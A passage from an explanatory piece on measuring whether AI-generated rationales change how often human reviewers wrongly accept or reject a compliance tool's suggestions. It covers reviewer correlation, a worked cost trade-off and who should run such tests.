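When every reviewer works in both arms, as in the test described above, differences in how lenient they are mostly cancel out. Reviewers can still react differently to rationales, as the three fraud analysts did to their explanations, so a test with three people mainly shows how those three react. Different reviewers' judgments of the same suggestion are also related, because people often make the same mistakes. If ten reviewers judge the same eight errors, the company has 80 judgments but evidence about only eight errors. The analysis should account for repeated judgments by the same reviewer and of the same suggestion.

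### Using the result

If rationales lower false acceptances without raising false rejections or review time, the company should keep them. Otherwise it has to weigh the errors against the time saved. Suppose rationales raise the false acceptance rate from 30% to 40%, lower the false rejection rate from 5% to 3%, and save two minutes per suggestion. Per 1,000 suggestions, 100 of them wrong, the company accepts ten more wrong mappings, makes 18 fewer false rejections and saves 2,000 minutes of review. If each false rejection leads to 20 minutes of rework, the total saving is 2,360 minutes. The rationales are worth having only if an extra wrong mapping does less harm than losing 236 minutes of staff time, or about four hours, and a missed legal duty could easily do more.

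The result applies to one tool, one type of decision and one group of reviewers. Williams recommends recording the tool's version, the task, the jurisdiction and the kind of document with every measurement, and measuring again when the tool or the law changes. A new model might make fewer mistakes but produce more convincing rationales for them, so an old false acceptance rate may not apply to it.

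The mortgage broker couldn't run this test alone. With 100 controls and one suggestion for each, it would have about ten wrong suggestions and perhaps one reviewer. Williams objects to leaving such measurements to individual organisations, because their tests are small and use different methods, and because these organisations are the least equipped to run them. A trade association could run one test across many brokers that use the same tool and are subject to the same rule. The tool's vendor could also run it, but it wants customers to adopt the tool, so independent experts should choose the suggestions and decide which are correct.
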